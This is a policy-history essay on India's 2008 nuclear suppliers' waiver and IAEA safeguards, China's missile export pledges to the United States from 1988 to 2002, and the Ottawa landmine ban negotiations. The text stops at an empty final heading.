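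At first the rules mainly required inspections of the goods sold. In 1992 the group also began to require full-scope, or comprehensive, safeguards, which cover all of a buyer's nuclear material. Only the five recognized nuclear powers were exempt. India could not accept these safeguards and keep a weapons program, so the rule closed most of the world market to it. Russia still sold to India. It relied on a 1988 agreement to build two large reactors at Kudankulam, and in 2001 it supplied fuel for the American-built reactors at Tarapur.

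Exclusion kept India's nuclear industry small. In 2006 India had 15 power reactors, which supplied 2.8% of its electricity, according to *Implementation of the India-United States Joint Statement of July 18, 2005* (2006), by India's Ministry of External Affairs. Most could generate only 220 megawatts, about a fifth as much as a typical American reactor. India also has little good uranium ore, and by 2008 a fuel shortage had cut its reactors' output to about half of capacity.

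The embargo did not stop India's weapons program. India tested again in 1998 and went on making plutonium. A weapons program needs much less uranium than a fleet of power stations, so the embargo hurt India's electricity supply more than its arsenal. It also pushed India to build its own reactors and reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used fuel, and most of these were closed to inspectors. The embargo may have had more effect on other governments, which could see the consequences of India's test. Robichaud notes that the CIA thought ten more states might develop nuclear weapons after 1974, but that only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea did. However, he credits alliances and the threat of sanctions as well as export controls.

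### From the joint statement to the waiver

President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced the outline of a bargain in Washington on 18 July 2005. In the White House's *Joint Statement Between President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh* (2005), Bush agreed to ask Congress to change American law and to work with allies to change international rules. Singh agreed to separate India's civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones and put the civilian ones under safeguards. He also promised to control exports, continue India's halt to nuclear testing and support a treaty to end the production of fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium used in nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Bush Promises India Nuclear Cooperation* called the deal a break with nearly three decades of American policy. American officials publicly stressed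 India's growing need for electricity, as in Voice of America's *Nuclear Deal With India*, but they also wanted India as a counterweight to China.

India then had to say which facilities were civilian. In March 2006 it published a plan to put 14 of its 22 power reactors, including some still under construction, under safeguards by 2014. India's Ministry of External Affairs wrote that the choice was India's alone and that neither side intended the deal to constrain the weapons program. The plan exempted from safeguards any facility that mattered to India's weapons, and even a purely civilian one inside a larger military site. It also exempted two breeder reactors at Kalpakkam, of a type that can produce more plutonium than it consumes. India agreed to close CIRUS in 2010.

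The plan extended inspections to only eight more reactors, although it listed 14, because inspectors already had access to four and India's agreement with Russia required inspections at the two in Kudankulam. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, also counted eight. They were among 16 reactors to which inspectors had no promise of access. By the ministry's figures, the share of generating capacity under safeguards would rise from 19% to 65%. Much of that increase came from the two Kudankulam reactors, each more than four times the size of a typical Indian reactor. The eight additions came to 1,760 megawatts, or about a quarter of the planned total.

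*Nuclear separation plan update* (Varadarajan, 2006) gives the timetable that Singh presented to parliament in May. India would place reactors under safeguards in stages, ending with the two at Narora in 2014, which would let it see whether fuel arrived before it opened the later ones to inspection.

Congress changed American law in December 2006, with conditions that included ending cooperation if India tested again. The IAEA's Board of Governors approved a safeguards agreement on 1 August 2008. The deal still needed approval from the suppliers' group, where any member could block it. At a meeting on 22 August, Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland raised concerns that the deal would undermine the NPT, according to WILPF, a women's peace organization. Almost half the group's members proposed a total of about 50 amendments.

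The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted a revised text by consensus on 6 September (*NSG Public Statement*, 2008). It referred to India's promises, which the country's foreign minister had publicly restated the day before. Varadarajan (2008) considered this reference the most important change for governments worried about proliferation, and also thought that India's growing economy had made suppliers keener to trade. The United States also put heavy pressure on governments that had doubts.

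The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers' Group (NSG)* (2008) allows members to sell India nuclear goods for use in civilian facilities under IAEA safeguards, even though India does not accept safeguards at all its nuclear facilities. Members must tell each other about sales they approve, and stricter rules still apply to sensitive technology. In the final step, the US Congress approved the American trade agreement with India that October.

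| Subject | What India promised | What India kept free |
|---|---|---|
| Power reactors | Safeguards on 14 of 22 by 2014 | Eight reactors, and the right to decide which future ones are civilian |
| Breeder reactors | Safeguards on future ones that it calls civilian | The two at Kalpakkam |
| Material for weapons | Closing CIRUS; support for a treaty ending production | Production until such a treaty exists |
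| Nuclear tests | A continued moratorium | The legal right to test |
| Exports | The suppliers' guidelines; no enrichment or reprocessing technology for states without it | No stated exception |

India was already doing several of the things it promised. Its testing moratorium dated from 1998, and the ministry wrote that its policy had long been to refuse to sell enrichment and reprocessing technology. Parliament had passed a new export-control law in May 2005, two months before the joint statement, although it may have done so partly with a deal in mind. The main new concessions were the eight reactors, the closure of CIRUS and the commitment to follow the suppliers' guidelines as they changed.

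The waiver left it unclear whether another Indian nuclear test would end the trade. Rediff's *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document* (2008) reports that the waiver makes no direct reference to a test. But the suppliers wrote that they were acting on the basis of India's commitments, including its testing moratorium, and any member can call for consultations. Under the group's general guidelines, a nuclear explosion is a leading reason to call for consultations and to consider stopping sales. India could therefore tell its public that it had won a "clean waiver", as an Embassy of India statement put it, while doubters could say that a test would have consequences.

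### Inspecting facilities instead of a country

A non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT must declare all its nuclear material. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes how inspectors check the declared stocks and look for secret sites, which the older form of these safeguards repeatedly failed to find. An undeclared reprocessing plant is a violation in such a state but can be legal in India, because inspectors there have rights only over what India has listed.

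Under the *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (INFCIRC/754, 2009), India places a facility under safeguards by notifying the agency "on the basis of its sole determination". When the agreement entered into force in May 2009, the list of safeguarded facilities was blank. India had reserved the right to decide first whether conditions were suitable, which in practice meant whether it would get fuel.

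India has much less freedom once it lists a facility. It may not use the facility for any military purpose. Safeguards end only when India and the IAEA agree that the facility is no longer usable for relevant nuclear work. The agreement lasts until safeguards have ended on everything it covers or both sides agree to terminate it. If the IAEA's board finds a violation, it can demand a remedy and then take further measures under the agency's statute.

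Safeguards also apply to nuclear material after it leaves a listed reactor. If India sends used fuel from a listed reactor to an unlisted reprocessing plant, the plant is subject to inspection while it handles that fuel. India accepted this "campaign" arrangement for a plant at Tarapur. If safeguarded and other material are processed together and cannot be measured separately, the whole batch comes under safeguards, and the two sides then agree on which part of the output remains covered. Without these rules, India could make plutonium in an inspected reactor and extract it at an uninspected plant.

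Under the agreement, how often inspectors may visit depends on the amount of nuclear material, which for plutonium is measured in kilograms. A reactor with no more than one kilogram of plutonium gets no routine inspections, and one that holds more than 60 kilograms, or could make that much in a year, is open to inspectors at all times. India's 220-megawatt reactors each produce roughly 100 kilograms a year in normal operation, which puts them above the 60-kilogram threshold. A listed reactor can therefore be inspected thoroughly while a similar unlisted reactor nearby is not inspected at all.

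Chellaney (2008), in *India-IAEA Safeguards Agreement Fact Sheet*, complained that the text largely resembled the IAEA's agreements with non-nuclear-weapon states. Singh had offered to assume the same responsibilities as countries such as the United States. But the United States opened its civilian facilities to inspectors voluntarily and can withdraw them from inspection, which India cannot do. India instead got a line in the preamble saying that it may take "corrective measures" to keep its reactors running if foreign fuel stops, but nobody defined these measures. Some critics feared that India would cite the phrase to remove a reactor from safeguards. The agreement's main provisions give it no such right, and no loss of fuel has yet tested the question.

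### The dispute over uranium

Supporters of the bargain said that India would never join the NPT, so without the deal inspectors would realistically have access to only six reactors instead of 14. They could also point out that India had not sold weapons technology to others, and that it was safer for a country capable of exporting it to follow the suppliers' rules than to remain outside them. IRNA's *NSG waiver marks the end of India's decades-long isolation from nuclear mainstream* (2008) reported that Singh called the waiver recognition of India's "impeccable non-proliferation credentials". The Arms Control Association's *Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2008) called the waiver "a nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions".

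One objection was that imported fuel would free India's own uranium for weapons, even if none of the imports went into them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country mines 300 tonnes of uranium a year. Its power stations need 500 tonnes and its weapons reactor needs 40, so it is 240 tonnes short. If it can import 250 tonnes for inspected power stations, its mines have to supply only the other 250, plus the 40 for weapons, which leaves 10 tonnes to spare. Even if inspectors account for all the imported uranium, the country can make more plutonium than before without generating less electricity.

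Because of this possibility, the Congressional Research Service (2006) wrote that the Bush administration was asking Congress to back a "lower level of assurance" than comprehensive safeguards give. American experts had said that the types of facilities covered matter as well as the number.

Supporters reasonably replied that more uranium does not produce more plutonium unless there is a reactor to put it in. In the example, the weapons reactor was already getting its 40 tonnes, and a government that puts weapons first would have kept supplying it during a shortage.

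But India had eight such reactors outside inspection. A 220-megawatt reactor of the Indian type uses around 30 tonnes of uranium a year when it makes electricity efficiently. Making weapon-grade plutonium means removing the fuel after about a seventh of the usual time, so the reactor would need around 200 tonnes a year. It could produce roughly 200 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about 40 weapons. Without imports, India could hardly have spared that much uranium. Imports made this more feasible, though it would still take a large share of India's uranium. There is no public evidence that India has done this, but nobody outside India can inspect those reactors to check.

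The critics also complained that the waiver rewarded a state for staying out of the NPT. Members had given up nuclear weapons partly in return for access to civilian technology, and India now had much of that access while keeping its weapons. If this had seriously weakened the treaty, some members would probably have left or threatened to leave over it. None has left since 2008, and few states could expect the same treatment as India, with its billion people and large market. Resentment among members is harder to measure. The NPT review conference ended without agreement in May 2026 for the third time in a row, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), but the reported disputes concerned Iran, North Korea and the arsenals of the great powers.

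### India's conduct since 2008

India kept the parts of the bargain that outsiders can check. It put two reactors in Rajasthan under the new agreement in October 2009, as Rediff's *India notifies separation plan to IAEA* reported, and had all 14 under safeguards by the end of 2014. It closed the CIRUS reactor on time. The IAEA has reported no diversion from the listed facilities. India also brought its Additional Protocol into force in 2014. In most countries such a protocol gives inspectors wider access, but India's mainly gives them information about its exports, so it does little to help them look for undeclared work.

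Fuel from Russia, Kazakhstan, Canada and other suppliers ended the shortage, and within a few years India's reactors were running at close to 80% of capacity. American companies gained less. They stayed out of the Indian market because a 2010 law exposed suppliers to claims after an accident. India replaced that law in 2025 with one that makes it much easier for them to enter, according to the EurAsian Times' *China's "Nuclear Veto" Remains India's Greatest NSG Obstacle*.

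India does not publish how much fissile material it produces. Outside estimates put its stock of weapon-grade plutonium at around 700 kilograms, with a wide margin of error. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that India had 60 to 70 warheads in 2008 and 180 in January 2025. For Pakistan, which got no waiver, it estimated 60 and 170. The similar growth makes it doubtful that imported uranium was the main cause of India's increase, although Pakistan may have been building partly in response to India's deal. Since CIRUS closed, India's known source of weapon-grade plutonium has been Dhruva, a reactor near Mumbai that makes perhaps 20 kilograms a year. Dhruva's output and the plutonium India already had could account for the increase. But analysts estimate the number of warheads largely from the plutonium they think India has, and they usually assume that the uninspected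 power reactors contribute none, so their estimates cannot be used to test that assumption.

India has had less success in joining the suppliers' group. It applied in May 2016, but the group took no decision at its Seoul meeting that June, according to World Nuclear News' *No decision on India's NSG membership* (2016). The group considers whether an applicant belongs to the NPT or a nuclear-weapon-free zone. The News International's *Balancing non-proliferation and commercial interest*, a Pakistani commentary, names China, Switzerland and Austria among the states that would not drop their opposition. It argues that the United States, which had pressed members to accept the waiver, had less leverage this time, and that China was stronger than in 2008 and had a closer interest in the result. India did join the Missile Technology Control Regime, a similar group for missiles, in 2016, but China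 is not a member of it. In June 2026 India was still collecting statements of support, most recently from Slovakia, according to The Tribune's *Slovakia reaffirms "constructive approach" for India's Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*.

India follows the Nuclear Suppliers Group's export rules but has no vote on them. Under the waiver, the chair consults India about changes, but members can adopt them even if India objects. In 2011 they tightened the conditions for selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. Lokmat Times (2019) describes this as undoing part of what India had won.

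### Pakistan's demand for equal terms

Pakistan, like India, is outside the NPT and accepts safeguards on its imported reactors. Farooq's *Joining the Club*, published in a Pakistani magazine, said that the 2005 joint statement had given India "virtual nuclear weapons status". Pakistan asked for a similar agreement, but Bush refused during a visit to Islamabad in March 2006, saying that the two countries had different needs and histories. He was surely thinking partly of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist whose network had sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

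Pakistan wanted rules that any state outside the NPT could meet. The 2008 waiver applies only to India and sets no criteria for other states, so Pakistan could not earn the same treatment by opening more reactors to inspection or tightening its export controls. Criteria open to all would have given Pakistan a reason to do both, but they might also have obliged suppliers to trade with a state that many of them did not trust.

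China still agreed to build Pakistan two more reactors at Chashma and later two larger ones at Karachi. The reactors are under IAEA safeguards, but Pakistan made no wider promises in return. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs states that China made full-scope safeguards a condition of its nuclear exports after joining the suppliers' group in 2004. Pakistan does not meet that condition, but China argued that an agreement made before it joined covered the sales. The United States disputed this, but it had less standing to object after obtaining an exception for India.

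Pakistan applied to join the suppliers' group a few days after India did in 2016. China argued that the group should first agree on criteria for all states outside the NPT. Pakistan had a practical reason to oppose India being admitted alone, because the group decides by consensus and India could then block Pakistan's admission permanently.

The dispute also affected a proposed treaty to end the production of fissile material, which India had promised to support. In May 2009 the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that negotiated the test ban, agreed on a program of work that included talks on such a treaty. Pakistan then blocked the program, arguing that a ban on future production would leave India permanently ahead and that the waiver had increased India's lead by releasing domestic uranium for weapons. Because the conference also works by consensus, Pakistan could stop the talks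 alone, and they have never properly begun.

Pakistan might have blocked negotiations on a fissile material treaty even without the waiver. It had objected since the 1990s to any treaty that ignored existing stocks, and the conference had already gone more than a decade without starting serious talks. But the waiver gave Pakistan a better argument and made India's promise easier to keep, because India can support the treaty in Geneva and go on making plutonium as long as Pakistan prevents the negotiations.

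## China's missile export pledges

Between 1988 and 2000, China promised several times to limit its missile exports, without joining the group of states that had written the rules for them. Nuclear suppliers could make their sales to India depend on its promises because India wanted to buy reactors and fuel, but China was a seller. The United States wanted it to sell fewer missiles, and in return for some of the promises lifted sanctions it had imposed over earlier sales.

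### The missile regime and its adherents

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is an informal export-control arrangement, like the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Canada, France, West Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States began negotiating it in 1983 and announced it in 1987. *China's Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan 2002) describes it as a set of voluntary guidelines with no legal authority.

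The guidelines mainly concern missiles that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. The founders chose 500 kg as roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, and 300 km as a distance that would matter in a regional war. An annex lists controlled goods in two categories. Category I covers missiles that meet this threshold and their main parts, such as rocket stages. Members should refuse nearly all requests for these, and may never sell factories to make them. Category II covers less sensitive goods, such as propellants and navigation equipment. Members decide on these exports case by case. In 1993 the members extended the guidelines to missiles of any range that a buyer intends to use for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

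A state outside the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) can become an adherent by declaring that it will follow the regime's guidelines. India did so in 2008, after harmonizing its export controls with the regime's. A 1990 American law gives the status some commercial value. It requires sanctions on foreign companies that knowingly sell listed goods for missile projects in countries that are not "MTCR adherents". The law counts a state as an adherent if it is a member, or if it controls the same goods to the same standards under an understanding with the United States. It exempts exports that an adherent's own laws authorize. China had no public law on missile exports until 2002, so before then a government pledge could hardly have qualified its companies for the exemption.

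### Why China objected

China took no part in negotiating the regime. According to Medeiros's doctoral thesis, *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (2002), which draws on interviews with American and Chinese officials, China heard of the regime unofficially, after it had negotiated the sale of about 30 missiles to Saudi Arabia. A Chinese state enterprise had also been developing the 600 km-range M-9 missile since 1984, purely for export. The new rules therefore threatened a business in which China had already invested and which was one of the few where its arms makers could compete.

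Chinese officials also thought the rules were unfair. The United States freely sold strike aircraft, which could deliver the same weapons more accurately, and supplied Britain with Trident missiles. In 1991 President Yang Shangkun compared the Americans to magistrates who may set fires while ordinary people may not even light lamps. Hua Di, a former Chinese missile engineer, called the threshold "arbitrary and groundless". China wanted the United Nations to discuss limits on all arms exports instead.

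The comparison with aircraft had some merit, but a ballistic missile arrives within minutes and few states could shoot one down, so a buyer could threaten a neighbor with a much better air force. China was right that it had been left out of writing the original text, but by the end of 1989 American officials were asking it to join, which would have given it a say in later revisions.

### Sanctions, pledges and waivers

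The first bargain that Medeiros describes, in March 1988, concerned Silkworm anti-ship missiles, which Iran had fired at oil tankers in the Persian Gulf. China never admitted supplying them, but its foreign minister said publicly that China had taken strict measures to keep them from reaching Iran. In exchange, the United States lifted the sanctions it had imposed in October 1987, which had suspended the easing of controls on high-technology exports to China.

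A second bargain followed in September 1988, after the United States discovered the Saudi sale. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci returned from Beijing with a private assurance that China would sell no more intermediate-range missiles to the Middle East. In return, the Reagan administration agreed to let Chinese rockets launch American satellites. Carlucci had not asked what "intermediate-range" meant, so nobody in Washington knew whether the assurance covered the M-9, for which Syria had already made a down payment.

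| Pledge | What the United States gave | What China promised | What American officials or press reports later alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1992 | Waiver of the 1991 sanctions | To observe the regime's guidelines and parameters | Delivery of 34 M-11 missiles to Pakistan |
| October 1994 | Waiver of the 1993 sanctions | No exports of ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of the threshold | Help with a missile factory in Pakistan, and technology for Iran |
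| June 1998 | A public statement by President Clinton on Taiwan | No exports that could help nuclear-capable missile programs in India or Pakistan | More help for Pakistan from late 1998 |
| November 2000 | Waiver of sanctions for past sales; satellite licenses resumed | No help for any country's nuclear-capable missiles; published export controls | Parts for Pakistan's Shaheen missiles in 2001 |

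The United States imposed the 1991 sanctions because China had sent Pakistan technology for the M-11, a smaller missile than the M-9. That November, Secretary of State James Baker made the first public visit to Beijing by a senior American official since the army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. China's leaders wanted to end their isolation, and Baker announced that they intended to observe the guidelines. He said he understood this to cover both missiles. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that China "may consider" observing the guidelines. Many in Congress would not accept another spoken promise, so President George H. W. Bush asked Premier Li Peng for a letter, which arrived in February 1992.

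Baker told Congress that China had specifically agreed to apply the guidelines to both missiles. Years later he acknowledged that there had been no agreement on the M-11. He also wrote in his memoirs that China had refused to say it "will observe" the guidelines and had insisted on "intends to observe".

China advertised the M-11 as carrying 800 kg for 290 km, just below the 300 km threshold. But a rocket flies farther with a lighter load, so the same missile could carry 500 kg farther than 300 km. China judged the missile by its advertised range, while the United States judged it by how far it could carry 500 kg.

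For most of 1992 China seemed to be keeping its promise. It canceled the sale of the M-9 to Syria and held back the M-11s that Pakistan had ordered. In September Bush approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan. China considered this a breach of a 1982 communiqué in which the United States had said it would gradually reduce such sales. Gordon Oehler, a former head of the CIA's Nonproliferation Center, testified in 1998 that China delivered 34 M-11s to Pakistan in November 1992. Medeiros thinks the delivery was probably retaliation for the F-16 sale. Both governments had apparently broken an informal promise as the other understood it, and both could cite vague wording in their defense.

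The Clinton administration imposed new sanctions in August 1993, but only for transfers of M-11 missile components. A finding that complete missiles had arrived would have required heavier penalties, but the State Department said the evidence was insufficient, though the CIA disagreed. China denied the allegations and said it would have to reconsider its pledge, which it had given in exchange for the removal of the 1991 sanctions. China in effect treated the pledge as conditional, while the United States treated it as permanent.

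In late 1993 China would not discuss an American offer to waive sanctions in exchange for a firmer pledge. The United States then approved the sale of a supercomputer and exempted commercial satellites from the sanctions. These steps restarted the talks but produced no agreement. The talks moved quickly only after June 1994, when Clinton stopped linking China's trade status to human rights.

The US-China joint statement of October 1994 settled the argument about the M-11. China promised not to export any ground-to-ground missile that could carry 500 kg for 300 km, regardless of its advertised performance. This was slightly stricter than the Missile Technology Control Regime, which allows rare exceptions. But the promise covered only missiles, and Chinese companies kept selling the parts and machinery for making them.

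### A rule without its list

American intelligence reportedly concluded in 1996 that China had given Pakistan blueprints and equipment for a missile factory near Rawalpindi. Chinese companies were also helping Iran to build missiles. When American officials raised these exports in 1995, the Chinese said for the first time that they had accepted the Missile Technology Control Regime's guidelines and parameters but not its annex. They added that they had never accepted the 1993 revision.

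The annex determines which exports the guidelines apply to, so a government that accepts the guidelines without the annex can decide for itself that a particular gyroscope or batch of steel isn't covered. The 1993 revision also mattered because China was helping Iran produce a missile with a range of only 180 km, which the original guidelines did not cover.

China may have found this loophole after the fact, but the American position was also inconsistent. According to Kan, the State Department argued that China had agreed to the guidelines but not the annex, yet also said that China had indicated it would control exports in line with both. In November 1991, American negotiators had examined every word of their own statement but paid less attention to the Chinese one.

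In early 1998 the Clinton administration offered to support China's membership and allow more satellite launches if China adopted effective controls and stopped helping missile programs in listed countries. China refused. Medeiros argues that the Americans were still offering commercial benefits when the dispute had become one about Taiwan. Two months later, while visiting China, Clinton said publicly that the United States did not support Taiwan's independence. China in turn promised to prevent exports that could "in any way" help India or Pakistan build missiles capable of delivering nuclear weapons.

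Chinese help for Pakistan's missile program increased again within months. China suspended arms control talks with the United States after an American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999. When the talks resumed, some Chinese officials argued that China had not broken its promise because it had helped only with missiles like the M-11, which they said could not carry nuclear weapons.

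The pledge of 21 November 2000 closed this gap by defining a nuclear-capable missile as one that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. Scoblic (2000) reported in *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions* that China also promised to publish a list of goods that would need an export license and to take special care with goods not on the list. The pledge did not mention the MTCR. When asked why China did not join the regime, an embassy spokesman said that there was no rush and that others had drawn it up without China.

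On the same day, eight years after the reported delivery of the M-11s, the United States formally found that Chinese entities had supplied Pakistan with complete missile systems, and it waived the penalty. Representative Christopher Cox complained in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Skip Sanctions After China Arms Vow* that the waiver had obtained "virtually the same promise" as in 1994. Cox had good reason to doubt that China would keep the new promise, but it went further than the 1994 statement, which covered only missiles. The new one covered help with developing them and required domestic rules.

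In August 2001 American newspapers reported that a Chinese company had sent Pakistan a dozen shipments of missile parts that year. The United States sanctioned the company in September. China denied the report, but had already argued that the pledge did not cover contracts signed before November 2000. That argument is hard to reconcile with the Chinese statement, which said that China had no intention of helping any country "in any way" and made no exception for old contracts. China later made a similar argument to defend its reactor sales to Pakistan.

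### The 2002 regulations and the failed application

China published its missile export regulations and a control list in August 2002. *Bridging the gap* (Huang, 2012), an analysis published by the British government, considers them relatively comprehensive and in some areas stricter than the Missile Technology Control Regime's guidelines. Exporters must apply to the commerce ministry for a license and provide documents about the buyer. The ministry has 45 days to decide and can consult the foreign ministry and the military. The most sensitive cases go to the State Council and the Central Military Commission, which oversee the government and the armed forces respectively. Customs officers check the license before the goods leave. Officials can also stop exports of items that are not on the list.

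The regulations made the argument about the annex much less important, because China now had a similar list of its own. They also gave Chinese officials a legal basis for punishing companies, which a letter to the American president could not do. But other governments still had no way to check how China used its licensing powers.

In 2004 China told the MTCR that it was ready to apply for membership. The regime admits new members by consensus, and several members, above all the United States, blocked China's entry because they doubted it would enforce its new rules. Zaborsky's *Does China Belong in the Missile Technology Control Regime?*, written shortly before the members met in Seoul that October, reports that the United States had by then sanctioned Chinese companies ten times, including three times in 2003.

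Zaborsky favored admitting China to the regime. It had already let in states such as Russia and Ukraine, which did not fully share the founders' views, and he thought that leaving China out would encourage it to keep selling. Sanctions had little effect on Chinese companies that did no business with Americans, but companies working on joint space projects would have something to lose. Opponents feared that China would use its vote to block stricter rules and would interpret existing ones as narrowly as it had interpreted its pledges. These fears were reasonable, because a member with a veto is harder to deal with than an outsider that breaks a promise. Other members would also have had to trust China with sensitive information.

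Huang found that the refusal discouraged Chinese officials from applying to a similar regime for conventional arms. They were frustrated that nobody had reciprocated what they saw as a gesture of goodwill. They admitted in private that enforcement was a problem. China is still outside the MTCR, which India joined in 2016.

### Promises resold or rules gradually built

China's exports to Pakistan are the strongest evidence that it repeatedly traded the same promise of restraint for US concessions. After each pledge, Chinese companies kept supplying Pakistan's missile program, and the United States imposed sanctions, then waived them in return for another pledge. The United States gave up little with each waiver because it only restored trade that the sanctions had stopped, but the waivers also showed China that it could settle a violation with a new promise. American officials made matters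 worse by overstating the scope of the pledges to Congress.

Weak control, rather than bad faith, may explain some of these exports. Yuan (2002), in *Assessing Chinese Nonproliferation Policy*, lists immature export controls among the causes, along with money, strategic interests and deliberate failure to enforce. In the 1980s relatives of senior leaders ran several of the arms exporters, which made them hard to restrain. But China's leaders were able to cancel the Syrian sale after taking a deposit. Poor supervision also does not easily explain why the 1992 delivery to Pakistan came soon after the sale of American fighters to Taiwan. Weak control more plausibly explains small shipments of goods with civilian uses, which even a determined government would struggle to police.

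There is also good evidence that the pledges changed China's behavior. During the 1990s China shifted from selling complete missiles to selling parts and know-how, and it sold to fewer countries. In 1997 it agreed to stop selling Iran two other types of anti-ship missile, after delivering about 150 of the 400 that Iran had ordered. The regime did not cover these missiles, and President Jiang Zemin made the promise over the objections of the military and the arms industry. The foreign ministry created an arms control department the same year.

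The pledges were only partly responsible for this change. Demand for missiles fell after the Iran-Iraq war ended in 1988, and cheap Russian weapons soon flooded the market. Chinese rocket companies could earn $15 million to $30 million from each satellite launch, with much less political trouble. The American satellite licenses may therefore have done more to reduce missile sales than the pledges they helped secure. The change also did not clearly improve safety, because a buyer that can make its own missiles no longer depends on the seller. By 2000 Pakistan was close to mass-producing short-range missiles with Chinese help.

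China's arms control officials did not always favor new pledges. In 1998 those in the foreign ministry opposed the promise on South Asia because they thought China was not ready to join the regime, and Jiang overruled them. By 2000, however, one Chinese negotiator told Medeiros that more pressure for a deal came from inside China than from the United States. When Medeiros finished his thesis in June 2002, he could still count the lack of published regulations as a serious failure. China issued them two months later, while American sanctions were still in place and shortly before Jiang was due to visit President George W. Bush in Texas. The negotiating history therefore supports each reading in part. China did not keep its promises about Pakistan, but the repeated bargaining helped produce export laws that it might not otherwise have adopted so soon.

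The latest official American assessments still distinguish between the Chinese government and Chinese companies. The Congressional Research Service's *China* (2026), published in May, states that the government has stopped transferring complete missile systems but that Chinese entities continue to engage in proliferation. In 2014, the press reported that Saudi Arabia had bought newer Chinese ballistic missiles in 2007, which raises some doubt about when the transfers stopped. "Entities" can also be misleading, because it includes state-owned companies as well as private traders.

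Most evidence about recent exports concerns parts and materials. The Congressional Research Service cites a State Department finding that in 2018 Chinese entities supplied goods on the regime's list to missile programs in Iran, North Korea, Syria and Pakistan. *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* (Rosa Hernández and Quinn, 2022) reports that the United States sanctioned three entities in China in 2021 over missile-related goods for Iran, North Korea and Syria. The Washington Times (2026) also names Russia as a buyer of Chinese nuclear or missile-related goods.

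The State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025) now describes the nonproliferation regime as important for preventing the spread of both weapons of mass destruction and their means of delivery. In 1991, Chinese officials had denied that missiles needed special rules at all. The United States still treats the old pledges as obligations. The State Department (2023) reviewed China's conduct under the heading of "missile commitments and assurances", more than thirty years after Li Peng's government sent its letter.

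## Landmines and the states that refused the ban

In the missile bargains, the United States pressed China to follow rules that China had not joined, but the United States itself stayed out of the complete ban on antipersonnel landmines. These mines explode when a person steps on them or comes close. A large group of governments agreed on the ban in 1997 despite American objections. Russia, China, India and Pakistan also stayed out.

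### Leaving the consensus forum

Until 1996 governments negotiated limits on mines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus. Some members wanted a ban, but others, including Russia, China, India and Pakistan, would accept only restrictions. They agreed on Amended Protocol II, which lets armies use antipersonnel mines if metal detectors can find them. Mines outside marked and guarded fields must also destroy themselves, usually within 30 days.

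In October 1996, Canada hosted a conference in Ottawa for governments that favored a ban. At its close, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised the delegates by inviting them back in December 1997 to sign a treaty that nobody had yet negotiated. Austria wrote a draft, and supporters discussed it in Vienna, Bonn and Brussels. Only governments that had endorsed a comprehensive ban could participate fully in the final conference, held in Oslo in September 1997. The conference's rules allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus failed, so no single government could block the text.

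Bower (2011) writes in *Authority in the Breach* that the negotiators took this approach because they expected that an absolute ban, even without some of the great powers, would do more against mines than a weaker agreement with wider support. Egypt and Iran, which have not joined the treaty, still complain that it was negotiated outside the United Nations, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025).

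### What the United States wanted at Oslo

The United States first tried to start talks in the Conference on Disarmament, another consensus forum. When that failed, it joined the Ottawa process in August 1997, two weeks before the Oslo conference, with five linked demands:

- An exception for mines in Korea.
- A definition of antipersonnel mines that left out those the United States packed together with antitank mines.
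- A delay. Either the treaty would enter into force only after 60 states had ratified it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council and three-quarters of the states that had made or used mines, or each party could put off some of its duties for nine years.
- Stronger verification.
- A right to withdraw when a state's supreme national interests were in danger.

The demand about Korea came from the military's plans for defending Seoul, which is less than 50 km from the border with the North. Mines there were meant to slow an invasion until reinforcements arrived. The demand about antitank mines also had a military reason. Soldiers on foot can easily clear antitank mines by hand, so American dispensers scatter antipersonnel mines among them. The draft treaty allowed antitank mines to have anti-handling devices, which set off the mine if someone tampers with it, and the American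 delegation argued that its antipersonnel mines did the same job.

Opponents replied that these mines would kill anyone who caught a tripwire, even a child who never touched an antitank mine. Until that year, the United States had itself classed them as antipersonnel mines. Any state with a hostile neighbor could have asked for the same exception as the one proposed for Korea. The nine-year delay would have let armies keep laying mines, and the alternative would have let either Russia or China block the treaty from entering into force, much as India had just become able to do with the test ban. Verification was less divisive, and the final text lets the parties send a fact-finding mission by majority vote.

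By the last days of the conference, the Americans were mainly asking for a transition period and protection for their antitank systems. They got neither, and on 17 September President Clinton announced that the United States would not sign. The conference adopted the treaty the next day, and 122 states signed it in December.

The Mine Ban Treaty forbids its parties to use, make, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines "under any circumstances" and allows no reservations. Parties have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their minefields, though they can ask for more time to clear them. A party can withdraw on six months' notice, but if it is at war when the notice expires, it remains bound until the war ends. The treaty needed ratification by any 40 states to enter into force, which it did in March 1999.

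### What the outsiders did afterwards

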